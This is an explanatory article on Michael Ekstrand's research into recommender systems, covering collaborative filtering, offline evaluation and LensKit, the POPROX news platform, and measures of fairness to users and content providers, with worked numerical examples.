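# Michael Ekstrand on fairness and human values in recommender systems

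## Ekstrand's career and how recommender systems are built and tested

Michael Ekstrand is an information scientist at Drexel University in Philadelphia who studies recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a typed query. Online shops, film and music services, news apps and job boards all use them. Ekstrand groups recommender systems with search engines and similar tools as "information access systems". He studies whether these systems work well for everyone they affect, including the people who receive recommendations and the authors, musicians and employers who hope to appear in them. He also leads LensKit, a free software package for building and testing recommenders.

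Ekstrand earned his doctorate in 2014 at the University of Minnesota, in GroupLens, the research group that runs the film-recommendation site MovieLens. According to Drexel University, he then co-led the People and Information Research Team at Boise State University, and he has been at Drexel since 2023. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. According to Boise State's *CAREER* project page, the grant was $482,081 and ran from August 2018 to February 2024. It funded research on how biases in recorded data, and in the tests researchers run on that data, distort what recommenders suggest and how good they appear to be. Ekstrand's team proposed to simulate users under different assumptions about how people choose items and measure how much each assumption changes the test scores.

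### Predicting taste from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour or ratings of many people. Ekstrand surveyed the method with his doctoral advisers, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan, in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2011), which starts from a small table of film ratings on a five-star scale.

| | Batman Begins | Alice in Wonderland | Dumb and Dumber | Equilibrium |
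|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 4 | ? | 3 | 5 |
| User B | ? | 5 | 4 | ? |
| User C | 5 | 4 | 2 | ? |

A question mark means that the user has not rated the film. In a real service, nearly every cell contains a question mark. The recommender predicts the missing ratings and gives each user a ranked list of films.

The oldest automated method, user–user collaborative filtering, finds people who have agreed with a user in the past and uses their ratings to predict that user's. To predict User A's rating of *Alice in Wonderland*, it first calculates each person's average rating, because some people rate more generously than others. User A averages 4 stars, User B 4.5 and User C about 3.67. It then converts each rating to its distance above or below that person's average. All three users, for example, rated *Dumb and Dumber* below their average.

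Next comes a similarity score for each pair of users. LensKit takes the cosine of the angle between two users' lists of distances, which runs from −1 for opposite tastes to 1 for identical ones. If a missing rating counts as zero, A's similarity to B is 0.50 and to C 0.55. Finally the software averages the neighbours' opinions of the film, weighting each by similarity, and adds the result to A's own average:

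p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ s(u,v) · [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |s(u,v)|

Here p(u,i) is the prediction for user u and item i, r̄ is a person's average rating, s is similarity, and the sums run over the neighbours v who have rated the item. B rated *Alice* 0.5 stars above B's own average and C rated it 0.33 above C's, so the weighted average is 0.41 and the prediction for A is 4.41 stars. The software repeats this for every film A has not rated and sorts the results.

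The same formula goes wrong where ratings are scarce. Only A has rated *Equilibrium*, one star above A's average. The formula therefore predicts that B would rate it 4.5 plus 1, or 5.5 stars on a five-star scale. Many systems start with simpler predictors, which add a user's typical offset and an item's typical offset to the overall average. For these, the survey describes a remedy called damping, which adds a constant to the number of ratings before dividing by it. With a constant of 25, a single rating one star above average raises the film's estimate by only 1/26 of a star, so the estimate stays near the overall average until more people have rated the film.

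Other forms of collaborative filtering use the same table. Item–item methods compare the columns and suggest films similar to those a user already likes. Matrix factorisation compresses the table into a short list of numbers for each user and each film, and predicts a rating by combining the user's list with the film's.

### Testing on stored data

Trying each new algorithm on live users is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on offline evaluation. They take a stored dataset, hide some of each user's past choices, and check whether the recommender finds them. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its own algorithm by 10% on this type of test.

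In *LensKit for Python*, Ekstrand (2018) gives a complete example in a few dozen lines of code. The example runs on a MovieLens dataset of 100,000 ratings by just under 1,000 people.

1. Split the users into five groups. Take one group as the test users and hide five ratings from each of them. Everything else, including the test users' remaining ratings, becomes the training data.
2. Train the algorithm, here a form of matrix factorisation, on the training data.
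3. Produce a list of 20 recommended films for each test user.
4. Score each list against that user's hidden ratings.
5. Repeat for the other four groups, then average the scores over all users.

General-purpose machine-learning tools tend to split the ratings without regard to who gave them. Ekstrand splits by user because a recommender in practice serves a person with a known history. A stricter version also limits the algorithm to learning from ratings made before the recommendation. This is closer to real use, but the researcher has to keep retraining the model as the test moves through the data.

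A common way to score a list is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are nearer the top. A relevant item at rank k adds 1/log₂(k + 1) points, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. Suppose a user has two hidden films and the recommender places them at ranks 1 and 3, for a total of 1.5 points. A perfect list would place them at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1.631, so the nDCG is 1.5 / 1.631 = 0.92. If the same two films were at ranks 9 and 10, the nDCG would be 0.36.

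Researchers treat the average of such scores as an estimate of effectiveness, meaning how well the lists meet users' needs. The estimate has known flaws. A film the user would have loved but never rated counts as a mistake, and an average of 0.64 could come from users who all score 0.64 or from a mixture of 0.92s and 0.36s.

### LensKit and the case for recommender engineering

When Ekstrand began his doctoral work, researchers often could not tell whether one published algorithm was better than another. He gave several reasons in his dissertation, *Towards Recommender Engineering* (2014). Papers described algorithms, especially their handling of unusual cases, too loosely for anyone to rebuild them exactly. They also left out details of their tests and used different metrics. Some compared a new method with a poor implementation of an old one, which made the improvement look larger than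 it was.

The film table shows how a small programming choice can change a prediction. The calculation above counted missing ratings as zero when comparing users. Another programmer could reasonably compare only the films that both users have rated. A's similarity to B then rises from 0.50 to 1, because they share a single film, while A's similarity to C rises only to 0.78, so B becomes A's closest neighbour. A system that uses only the closest neighbour would predict 4.33 stars for *Alice* under the first rule and 4.5 under the second, though both programmers would report running user–user collaborative filtering.

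LensKit began in 2010 to address this. It gives researchers tested versions of the classic algorithms, a standard way to add new ones, and shared code for splitting data and computing metrics, so they can test different algorithms in the same way. In *Rethinking the recommender research ecosystem*, Ekstrand, Ludwig and colleagues (2011) used LensKit to repeat earlier comparisons of algorithms and found limitations in some of the original results.

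In his dissertation, Ekstrand argued that the field knew that recommendation worked but had little understanding of how. Developers could either use a standard algorithm and hope it suited the application, or do what amounted to basic research for every new product. He wanted them instead to establish what the users and the operator need, examine the properties of the domain, such as how many items a typical person consumes and what each one costs them, and choose an algorithm from known principles. He called this approach recommender engineering. He imagined a handbook of these principles but thought it was at least a decade away, and he acknowledged that human behaviour might be too noisy for the idea to succeed. His own contribution was smaller: LensKit, experiments on how to configure common algorithms and whether they make different mistakes, and a study of how users perceive their recommendation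 lists.

The first LensKit, written in Java, supported more than 50 publications between 2011 and 2018. Ekstrand's team had built the testing procedure into the software to make it hard to run a test badly. But nobody had settled what a good test was, and when Ekstrand replaced the software, he concluded that this approach "has held our research back more than it has helped the field". The group had to work around its own tool whenever it wanted to study evaluation itself.

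The Python version provides the parts, and the researcher writes each step of the procedure in a script that others can read, check and change. This gives less protection against mistakes, but the script records what the researcher did. Ekstrand reports that anyone can rerun his group's extended study of book authors' gender from start to finish with one command and about two days of computing.

LensKit is still active, and its developers published version 2026.5.0 in November 2026, according to its download page, *Python recommendation tools*. Experiments can still differ even when they use the same software. *2026 Releases* (2026) lists an increase in the default length of most models' vectors from 50 to 64 numbers, so papers that report "default settings" without the version may have tested different models.

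### POPROX, a live news recommender

Offline tests cannot show how people react to a recommendation they have never seen. Large companies can find out by changing the product for some of their customers, but most academics don't have users to test on. POPROX, the Platform for OPen Recommendation and Online eXperimentation, is an attempt to provide them. Since January 2025 it has sent subscribers in the United States a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories, with ten for each reader, according to Clemson University's *Is it possible to get your daily news in a smarter way?*. The subscribers have agreed to take part in research, and outside researchers can run their own recommenders on the platform. Ekstrand is one of six principal investigators.

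In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, Higley, Burke, and colleagues including Ekstrand (2025) described what happened when they tried to build a working system from the research literature. Building it was an unplanned test of the hopes Ekstrand had expressed in his dissertation.

Many published models learn about each article from the people who clicked on it. This works on a stored dataset, where the articles never change, but fails in a newsletter, where each morning's stories are new. The team chose NRMS, a model that uses only headlines, and trained it on MIND, a public dataset of news reading. The Associated Press (AP) labels its stories with topics, people and places, but MIND uses different labels, so the model could not learn from most of the AP's labels.

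New subscribers also expect to state their interests, and POPROX asks them to rate 14 topics on a five-point scale. Commercial news products commonly offer such controls, but the team found no news-recommendation research that used readers' declared interests in this way. They improvised by feeding the model a written definition of each topic as though it were a headline, scoring interest and disinterest separately, and subtracting one from the other. This worked acceptably for readers with narrow interests. The team remained unsure how much weight to give stated interests relative to clicks, and they continued to judge the results largely by reading the newsletters themselves.

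Satisfaction was also hard to measure. Many people read the headlines without ever clicking, so clicks miss much of what they think. The team added a short weekly survey, but very few subscribers answered it.

Higley and colleagues found that many of the separate fixes researchers have published for bias, unfairness and lack of variety act at the same point in the system, by reordering the list after the model has scored it. Two such fixes can undo each other, so a builder cannot simply install both. The team therefore urged researchers to test whole systems as well as single models, design models that builders can adapt, document how they prepare data, and examine how quality varies across readers and topics as well as its average.

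This is one team's account of one small, non-commercial service, and a company with more engineers might have worked around some of the gaps. But several of the authors have spent their careers researching recommender systems, and if they could not find a usable method for a routine feature, a newcomer probably couldn't either. Eleven years after Ekstrand guessed that the handbook was at least a decade away, he and his co-authors wrote that the field's advances "do not yet 'add up'" to the knowledge needed to build a real recommender.

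An August 2026 trade-site article, *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*, describes a five-week experiment on the platform with 120 readers, in which changes to the algorithm increased both the variety of stories people saw and the variety they read. The project aims for about 10,000 subscribers but has not published a current count.

### The vocabulary of fairness

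Ekstrand and Konstan also taught a course on recommender systems through the online platform Coursera, using LensKit, which was also used in a graduate class. Teaching helped lead Ekstrand to work on fairness. On the podcast Recsperts, he recalled that while training people to build these systems, he began to wonder whether the systems were good for society. When he entered the field, many people expected recommendation to help small producers find customers anywhere. He wanted to know whether that opportunity was reaching people widely or was concentrated along familiar lines of gender and race.

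Ekstrand surveyed the problem with Anubrata Das, Robin Burke and Fernando Diaz in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph first circulated as *Fairness and Discrimination in Information Access Systems*. They meant it as an overview of a field they considered too young for a full history. The basic distinction is among three groups of people a system can treat unfairly: consumers, providers and subjects. In a news recommender, consumers are the readers, and consumer fairness concerns whether the system serves some of them worse than others. Providers are the reporters and publishers whose articles compete to be recommended, and provider fairness concerns whether each gets a reasonable chance of attention. Subjects are the people the articles are about. They may neither read the newsletter nor write for it, but they have a stake in whether it shows their town only when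 there is a crime.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between individual and group fairness. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, while group fairness requires that groups, such as women and men, fare comparably. The groups need not be ones listed in discrimination law. Ekstrand gives the example of first-time authors competing against authors with a fourth or fifth book.

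A recommender can be fair to groups but unfair to individuals. Suppose two women and two men have written equally good books, and a recommender always features the same woman and the same man. Women and men receive equal attention, so the group measure is perfect, but the other two authors receive none.

One fairness score cannot serve everyone. A reader gets a poor list, a writer gets too little attention, and a subject is portrayed inaccurately, and these harms have no common unit. Combining them requires an ethical decision about how much a reader's inconvenience counts against a writer's income, and that decision isn't visible in the resulting score. Ekstrand later co-wrote an article on this problem, *The Multisided Complexity of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. On the podcast he called fairness "essentially contested", a philosophers' term for an idea whose meaning people will always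 dispute. He distinguishes fairness from bias, by which he means a mismatch between the data and what the data should represent. Bias often causes unfairness, but a designer can also introduce bias deliberately to correct it. He advises starting with a particular concern about a particular group of people, and choosing the measure afterwards.

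## How well a recommender serves different users

An average score can rise while some users get worse recommendations. Suppose 900 users have an average nDCG of 0.30 and 100 have 0.10, for an overall average of 0.28. A change to the algorithm then raises the majority's score to 0.32 and lowers the minority's to 0.05. The overall average rises to 0.293, so the change would pass a standard test even though it halved the minority's score. If each group counted equally, the average would fall from 0.20 to 0.185 and the change would fail the test.

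### Differences by gender and age

Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, compared these two ways of averaging on a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and the listening histories of about 359,000 users of the music site Last.fm. Both datasets give the age and gender of most users, and men are the majority in both. The researchers scored each algorithm by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, averaged over users. Results were broadly similar across groups, but several algorithms were moderately more accurate for the largest ones. On Last.fm, item–item filtering worked better for some age groups when it counted how often a person had played each artist, and for others when it ignored the counts.

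In a larger study a year later, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues found that the measured effectiveness of recommendations differed between demographic groups for both films and music. Larger groups sometimes, but not always, scored better, so group size alone could not explain the differences.

They also concluded that popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders and their tests to favour items that are already popular, probably makes matters worse for some groups. The earlier poster by Ekstrand and Pera gives a likely mechanism. The largest and most active groups of users largely determine which items are popular, so a test that rewards popular recommendations also rewards algorithms that suit those users.

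Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the 2018 study with 358,868 Last.fm users and the same 6,040 MovieLens users. They trained a matrix factorisation model, hid 20% of each test user's items and scored lists of 1,000 recommendations. By their account, the 2018 study had found statistically significant differences by gender on both datasets but by age on only one. They found differences by both gender and age on both datasets. Recommendations for women had lower nDCG than those for men, and scores fell steadily with age once they divided Last.fm users into age groups of roughly equal size.

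The gender gap depended on the metric. It was not significant on either dataset under mean reciprocal rank, which considers only the position of the first relevant item. The lists may therefore have placed the first good recommendation as high for women as for men, but left out more of women's other choices or ranked them lower.

Neophytou and colleagues then trained a second model to predict each user's nDCG from personal characteristics. As a check, they included the last digit of the user's ID, which should predict nothing. The strongest predictor was usage, meaning how much each person had listened or how many films they had rated. The popularity of the person's choices came next, ahead of age, country and gender. Usage varied between groups. On Last.fm, 24% of users aged 34 or over were in the lowest of seven usage bands, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under. The highest band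 included 16% of men and 11% of women.

Lower use of the service may explain why women and older people get worse recommendations. Poor recommendations may also lead people to stop using the service, which leaves the algorithm with less data about people like them. Neophytou and colleagues describe this as a vicious cycle. Neither their study nor the 2018 one changed the recommendations people received, so neither can show whether low use or poor recommendations came first.

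The test itself may also explain part of the link with usage. Hiding 20% of each person's items leaves 4 hidden films for someone who has rated 20 and 20 for someone who has rated 100. The average nDCG of a random list would be about 1.8 times as high for the second person, because the list has more chances to include a hidden film. Data cleaning could have the opposite effect. Neophytou and colleagues removed Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, about 10% of the total. Since women and older people are more often light users, this may have removed some of the people the system served worst.

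Another limitation is that both datasets record gender only as "male" or "female", and 9% of Last.fm users have no recorded gender. Neophytou and colleagues used the two categories because the data offered no others, and stressed that they did not mean to suggest that gender is binary. A gap between the two recorded groups still matters to the people in them. But the studies could not measure how well the systems serve non-binary users, who either chose an inaccurate label or left the question blank.

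### Why the scores themselves can be wrong

All these scores come from offline tests, which treat unrecorded preferences as dislikes. Tian and Ekstrand (2020) estimated the resulting error in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* by simulating users whose preferences they knew completely.

1. Generate a set of users and all the items each would like.
2. Turn some of those items into recorded purchases, either at random or with popular items more likely to appear.
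3. Hide 20% of each user's purchases and have each recommender produce a list of 50 items.
4. Score the list against the hidden purchases, as in an ordinary test, and again against everything the user would like.

The difference between the two scores is the error. The researchers tuned the simulation to resemble three real datasets and ran it 100 times for each setting. One recommender was an "oracle" that had access to every user's true preferences, and another listed the most popular items.

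The ordinary test generally underestimated precision, the share of recommended items that are relevant, and it underestimated the oracle more than the popularity list. The simulation that Tian and Ekstrand considered most realistic imitated 5 million purchases on the video-game store Steam. In that simulation, the oracle beat the popularity list on precision in every run and on nDCG in 85% of runs. It won on recall, the share of relevant items that are recommended, in only 5% of runs, and it never won on mean reciprocal rank.

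A perfect recommender can score lower than a list of popular items because it has too many good items to choose from. Suppose a user would enjoy 500 games and has bought 10, of which the test hides 2. That leaves 492 games the recommender could correctly recommend. If it picks 50 of them at random, it will include only 0.2 hidden games on average. If both hidden games are bestsellers, the popularity list includes both.

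How often this happens depends on the simulation's assumptions. When the simulated users had correlated tastes, so that people who liked one game tended to like certain others, the oracle won at least 89% of runs on every metric. Correlated tastes sound more realistic, but that version matched the Steam data poorly. The simulation also assumed that users never bought anything they disliked. The study shows that a standard test can reject a perfect recommender, but it can't show how often published comparisons have made this mistake.

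One attempted fix is to have the algorithm rank the hidden items against a small sample of other items, called decoys, instead of the whole catalogue. A smaller sample is less likely to contain something the user would enjoy. But Ekstrand and Mahant (2017), in *Sturgeon and the Cool Kids*, found that popularity bias undermines tests that use random decoys. The hidden items tend to be popular, because people have chosen them, while a random sample of a large catalogue is mostly obscure. An algorithm can therefore do well just by picking popular items.

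They predicted this effect mathematically but did not detect it in their experiments. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) did detect it in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, most clearly in a MovieLens dataset of 25 million ratings and 59,047 films, where a small share of the films attract most of the ratings. Algorithms that favour popular films kept high scores as the number of random decoys increased, but their scores fell sharply when they had to rank the full catalogue. Choosing decoys in proportion to their popularity removed most of this advantage.

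Ihemelandu and Ekstrand then ran 500 simulations to see which approach came closest to the score that complete information would give. Ranking the full catalogue made every algorithm look worse than it was. Both kinds of sampling reduced the error, and random decoys came closest. The researchers still recommended popularity-weighted decoys, which is sensible because random decoys may come closer only because an overestimate offsets an underestimate. The size of the error also varied between algorithms, so developers comparing two systems cannot assume that the errors cancel out.

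Test design can change which users appear to be badly served. Ekstrand and Pera repeated their comparison with test data selected by item instead of by user, a method intended to neutralise popularity bias. Several smaller groups, especially age groups, then scored substantially higher than the larger ones. Ekstrand and Pera could not say which result was closer to people's actual experience. The demographic gaps in these studies are therefore evidence that an average can hide differences, but weak evidence of how large those differences are in a real service.

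### Reporting more than an average

In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023), Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz proposed that researchers report how scores are spread across users, as well as the average. They also proposed reporting results separately for different groups of users and for other people the system affects, such as the artists it recommends.

They demonstrated the idea with a fictional company considering whether to replace its item–item recommender with matrix factorisation. The test covered 1,500 users and measured rank-biased precision, with a reader's chance of continuing from each item to the next set at 80%.

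| Algorithm | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.173 |
| Item–item | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.163 |
| Most popular items | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.134 |

The two personalised algorithms have similar mean scores, and the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.071), but the median score is 75% higher with matrix factorisation. At least a tenth of users get almost no benefit from either algorithm, and the proposed replacement does not help them. The popularity list has a respectable mean, but its median rounds to zero, so about half the users get almost no benefit from it.

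A company also needs to know who gains and who loses from a change, which it can see by subtracting each user's old score from their new one. In the opening example, this would show 100 people losing half their score. Ekstrand and colleagues gave two examples from a search competition. One pair of systems had an average difference of 0.003, which was statistically significant, but no query changed by more than about 0.04 and users would probably not notice. Another pair had an average difference of 0.06, which was not significant, although some queries changed by as much as 0.6. A significance test estimates whether chance could explain an average difference, not whether the difference matters to anyone. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, published recommender research often omits even this test.

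The experiment is also uncertain, because splitting the data differently or starting the training from different random numbers can change the results. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore ran their example 50 times. This takes more computing time, and the resulting distributions don't produce an obvious winner as a single average does. They accepted both drawbacks, arguing that the complexity is part of the decision, since someone has to judge whether a gain for many users justifies a loss for a few.

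### Judging a list by its worst-off user

A stricter approach gives priority to the person a list serves worst. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023), Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra developed this approach from recall, a metric used in about a third of full papers at the field's main conference. They define a recall-oriented user as someone who needs every relevant item, such as a researcher reviewing the literature. That person has to read down to the lowest-ranked relevant item, so its position determines how well the list serves them.

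Fairness matters here because people who make the same request can have different needs. A recommender has the same data on two people who have watched *Jaws* and *Piranha*, but one may want more horror films set at sea and the other more horror films from the 1970s. Diaz and colleagues therefore consider every combination of a list's relevant items that a user might want. Three relevant items give seven possible users: three who want only one item, three who want two, and one who wants all three. The worst-off user is the one who wants only the lowest-ranked of the three.

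Lexicographic recall, or lexirecall, is a method by Ekstrand and his coauthors that compares two ranked lists by the position of the lowest-ranked relevant item in each. If there is a tie, it compares the next-lowest relevant item, and so on up the list.

| | Positions of relevant films | nDCG | Lowest relevant film |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 1, 2 and 9 | 0.91 | 9 |
| List B | 3, 4 and 8 | 0.58 | 8 |

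List A has a much higher nDCG, but lexirecall ranks List B above it because List B's lowest relevant film is one place higher. If a list omits a relevant film, lexirecall places that film at the bottom of the catalogue, so a recommender cannot improve its result by returning fewer items.

The philosophical basis is John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a decision by its value to the worst-off person. Diaz and colleagues contrast this with average utilitarianism, which they see as the assumption behind conventional metrics. Common needs can outweigh rare ones in an average, but under the difference principle no gain to better-off users can compensate for a loss to the worst-off.

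The example also shows why someone might reject the principle here. List B moves one film up one place and the other two down two places each. For someone choosing a film for the evening, List A is surely better. Diaz and colleagues present lexirecall as a tool for when people need to find everything relevant, just as reciprocal rank suits people who need only one good result.

In experiments by its creators, lexirecall broadly agreed with existing recall metrics, but distinguished better between systems and was more stable when relevance data were missing. That stability is useful given the errors in offline tests. But the worst-off user it considers is one of several hypothetical people who might have made the same request, so the method does not identify a demographic group that a service treats badly. Its creators also say that clicks and user studies cannot validate it, because it is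 designed to emphasise needs that are rare in such data.

### User fairness without demographic labels

Many datasets contain no information about age, gender or race, so recent work often measures fairness between individuals instead. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available measures in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*. Most measure how much scores vary between users, for example by their standard deviation. Another measures whether similar users receive similar items, but not whether those items are any good. None combined the similarity of users with the quality of their recommendations.

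Rampisela and colleagues introduced a measure that does, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF). For each pair of users, it multiplies their similarity by the difference between their scores, then averages the products over all pairs. Lower values are fairer. Suppose two users have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. If their histories have a similarity of 0.9, the pair contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the similarity is 0.1, the pair contributes 0.04. The reasoning is that people with different histories cannot expect equally good results.

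A developer could use this reasoning to excuse the problem that the earlier studies were designed to expose. In the opening example, suppose the 100 minority users share no listening history with the other 900, and everyone within each group has the same score. PUF would be zero, a perfect result, both before and after the change, even though the minority's score fell by half. A low PUF can also reflect poor recommendations for everyone. On a dataset of shared videos, the least effective of the seven algorithms that Rampisela and colleagues tested had the best PUF. The measure is useful for finding similar people who get unequal service, but a developer would still need to check effectiveness and, where possible, compare groups.

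Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) criticised the field for repeatedly changing its metrics while "optimization on historical data still dominates". They wanted researchers to put more effort into understanding what they were measuring.

In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) used Last.fm data in which users aged 12 to 16 account for about 7% of listening and those aged 17 to 29 for 73%. They tested algorithms and compared the mix of genres that each age group listened to. Children's tastes differed from those of the majority, and the majority's tastes influenced what the algorithms recommended to children. But children did not necessarily get worse recommendations, which fits the 2018 finding that small groups do not always have lower scores. Training the algorithms specifically for children did not always make the recommendations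 more personal.

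## Whose work gets shown

A recommender can determine whether anyone finds an author's or musician's work. Ekstrand has studied fairness to these creators, called provider fairness, by counting whose books algorithms recommend and by developing measures of how a system divides attention.

### Women authors in book recommendations

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2019) asked whether recommenders help women authors reach readers, hinder them or make no difference. Datasets of people's reading don't record authors' gender, so the researchers combined six public sources.

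1. Take reading records from three websites: 22.5 million ratings from Amazon, 1.1 million records from BookCrossing and 189 million from Goodreads, including books that users added to a "shelf" without rating.
2. Use each book's ISBN to find it in the catalogues of Open Library and the Library of Congress, and treat all editions of a work as one book.
3. Look up the first listed author by name in the Virtual International Authority File, a directory that pools author records from libraries around the world.
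4. If every matching record that states a gender agrees, use that gender. If the records conflict, mark the book as ambiguous.

Ekstrand and Kluver could assign an author gender to 58% of the BookCrossing books, 35% of the Goodreads books and 29% of the Amazon books. They did not know whether the excluded books were more often by women or by men. They chose not to guess the missing genders from names or photographs, because such guesses rely on stereotypes. The directory contained no non-binary authors, a limitation it shares with the film and music data.

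Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books whose author's gender is known. The next table gives women's share at each later stage, again counting only authors whose gender is known. The algorithms in the table were trained on all reading records, without the rating values.

| Women's share (%) | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the dataset | 30.6 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
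| Reading records | 38.9 | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Average reader's profile | 39.4 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| User–user recommendations | 40.1 | 39.3 | 42.2 |
| Item–item recommendations | 36.5 | 45.4 | 49.1 |
| Matrix factorisation (least squares) | 39.8 | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| Matrix factorisation (pairwise ranking) | 38.3 | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| Most popular books | 48.6 | 39.0 | 42.4 |

Readers chose books by women more often than the catalogue alone would predict, and most algorithms recommended them at a rate within a few percentage points of the average reader's. But item–item filtering recommended the most books by women on BookCrossing and Goodreads and the fewest on Amazon, so a developer could not use results from one site to pick a "fair" algorithm for another.

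Whether 45% is too low depends on the comparison. That figure is twice the Library of Congress share, but the Library's catalogue includes decades of older books. According to the economist Joel Waldfogel (2023), women published a third as many books as men in 1970, and by 2020 they wrote most new books. Ekstrand and Kluver did not claim to know the right share.

Averages also conceal how an algorithm treats individual readers. For 1,000 readers on each site, Ekstrand and Kluver compared the gender balance of past reading with the balance of 50 recommendations. They converted both to log-odds, the logarithm of women's share divided by men's, and fitted a line:

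log-odds of list = b + s × log-odds of profile + random variation

If the slope s is 1 and b is zero, the recommendations have the same gender balance as the reader's books. If the slope is 0, the reader's balance has no effect. With s at 0.5 and b at zero, a reader whose books are 80% by women (odds of 4 to 1) gets recommendations that are 67% by women (odds of 2 to 1). Most algorithms trained on reading records had slopes above 0.5. Those trained on star ratings had smaller slopes and recommended more books by men to readers with evenly balanced profiles. In one extreme case, matrix factorisation on BookCrossing ratings made 50,000 recommendations to 1,000 readers using only 69 different books.

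In the peer-reviewed version, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) reached the same broad conclusion that algorithms usually pass on at least some of a reader's tendency, but differ in how strongly they do.

The preprint also measured how changing the gender balance affected accuracy. A simple re-ranker goes down the original list and repeatedly picks the highest book that would not worsen the gender imbalance. For algorithms trained on reading records, aiming for equal numbers of women and men reduced mean reciprocal rank, a measure of accuracy, by 2% to 8%. Aiming for the reader's own past balance reduced it by at most about 4%, and in one case improved it slightly. A cruder version that permanently discards the books it skips reduced it by 4% to 15%.

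These losses are probably acceptable for many services, but they are only estimates from offline tests. The re-rankers also accepted every book with no known author gender as soon as they reached it, so they left much of the list unchanged.

A recommender may also change what people read, and therefore the data it later learns from. Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, looked for signs of this on Goodreads, which introduced algorithmic recommendations in 2011. They measured activity, diversity and author gender in the reading data, then retrained several algorithms on successive periods and measured their recommendations the same way. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the launch from the effects of other changes on the site around the same time.

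### Expected exposure

Counting the women in a list doesn't account for where they appear, and a book in first place gets far more attention than one in fiftieth. Even a recommender that estimates relevance perfectly has to rank one of two equally good books first. If it always ranks the same one first, that book will always get more attention.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), Diaz, Mitra and colleagues proposed a way to measure this advantage. They start with a browsing model, an assumption about how far down the list people read. In the simplest version, a reader moves from each item to the next with probability γ, so the item at rank k gets an attention weight of γ^(k−1). With γ at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

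A system may use stochastic ranking, which means it can order the same items differently each time it answers the same request. An item's expected exposure is its average weight over those orderings:

e(d) = Σ P(ranking) × γ^(rank of d − 1)

Diaz and colleagues argue that items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. The target comes from an ideal system that puts all the relevant items first and shuffles them. If there are m relevant items, each should receive the average of the first m weights:

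e* = (1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ))

For two relevant books and γ at 0.5, the target exposure is 0.75 each. A system that always puts book A first gives it an exposure of 1 and the other book 0.5. The loss is the squared distance from the target, (1 − 0.75)² + (0.5 − 0.75)² = 0.125. If the system flips a fair coin to decide the order, each book averages 0.75 and the loss is zero.

Expanding the square separates two different failings:

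Σ(e − e*)² = Σe² − 2Σ(e × e*) + Σe*²

The first term, disparity, is large when a few items get most of the attention. The sum in the second term measures relevance, meaning how much attention goes to items that deserve it. The last term is the same for every system. Adding an irrelevant book C, with a target of 0.25, shows why the first two terms are both necessary.

| System | Exposure of A, B and C | Disparity | Relevance | Loss |
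|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.125 |
| Coin flip for A and B, then C | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Shuffle all three | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.167 |

Shuffling everything produces the lowest disparity and the worst loss, because it takes attention from the relevant books and gives it to C.

Real systems only estimate relevance, so Diaz and colleagues tested ways to add randomness to existing rankings. Drawing items one at a time, with higher-scoring items more likely to come first, worked better than swapping random pairs. This held at every level of disparity, for both film recommendations and search results. Training a model directly on expected exposure improved its overall trade-off between disparity and relevance by 3.9%.

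The principle protects only items that someone has judged equally relevant. If those judgments already undervalue a group's work, a system with a perfect score preserves the disadvantage. Diaz and colleagues suggest using a different target in such cases. Equal exposure on average may also mean little to an author whose book suits only a few requests, since the random rankings for those requests can all place it low. Diaz and colleagues leave open how much randomness users will tolerate.

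To measure group fairness, a researcher adds up the exposure of each group's items and compares the totals with a target. These totals don't show which users see which items. Suppose one job advert gets exposures of 1 among men and 0.5 among women, and an equally suitable advert gets the reverse. The totals are equal, but the service is steering men and women towards different jobs. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends expected exposure to a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, which makes this pattern visible.

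### When fairness metrics disagree

Other researchers have proposed many ways to score the fairness of a ranking. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), Amifa Raj and Ekstrand rewrote several of these measures in a common notation, ran them on the same data and tested how sensitive they were to their settings.

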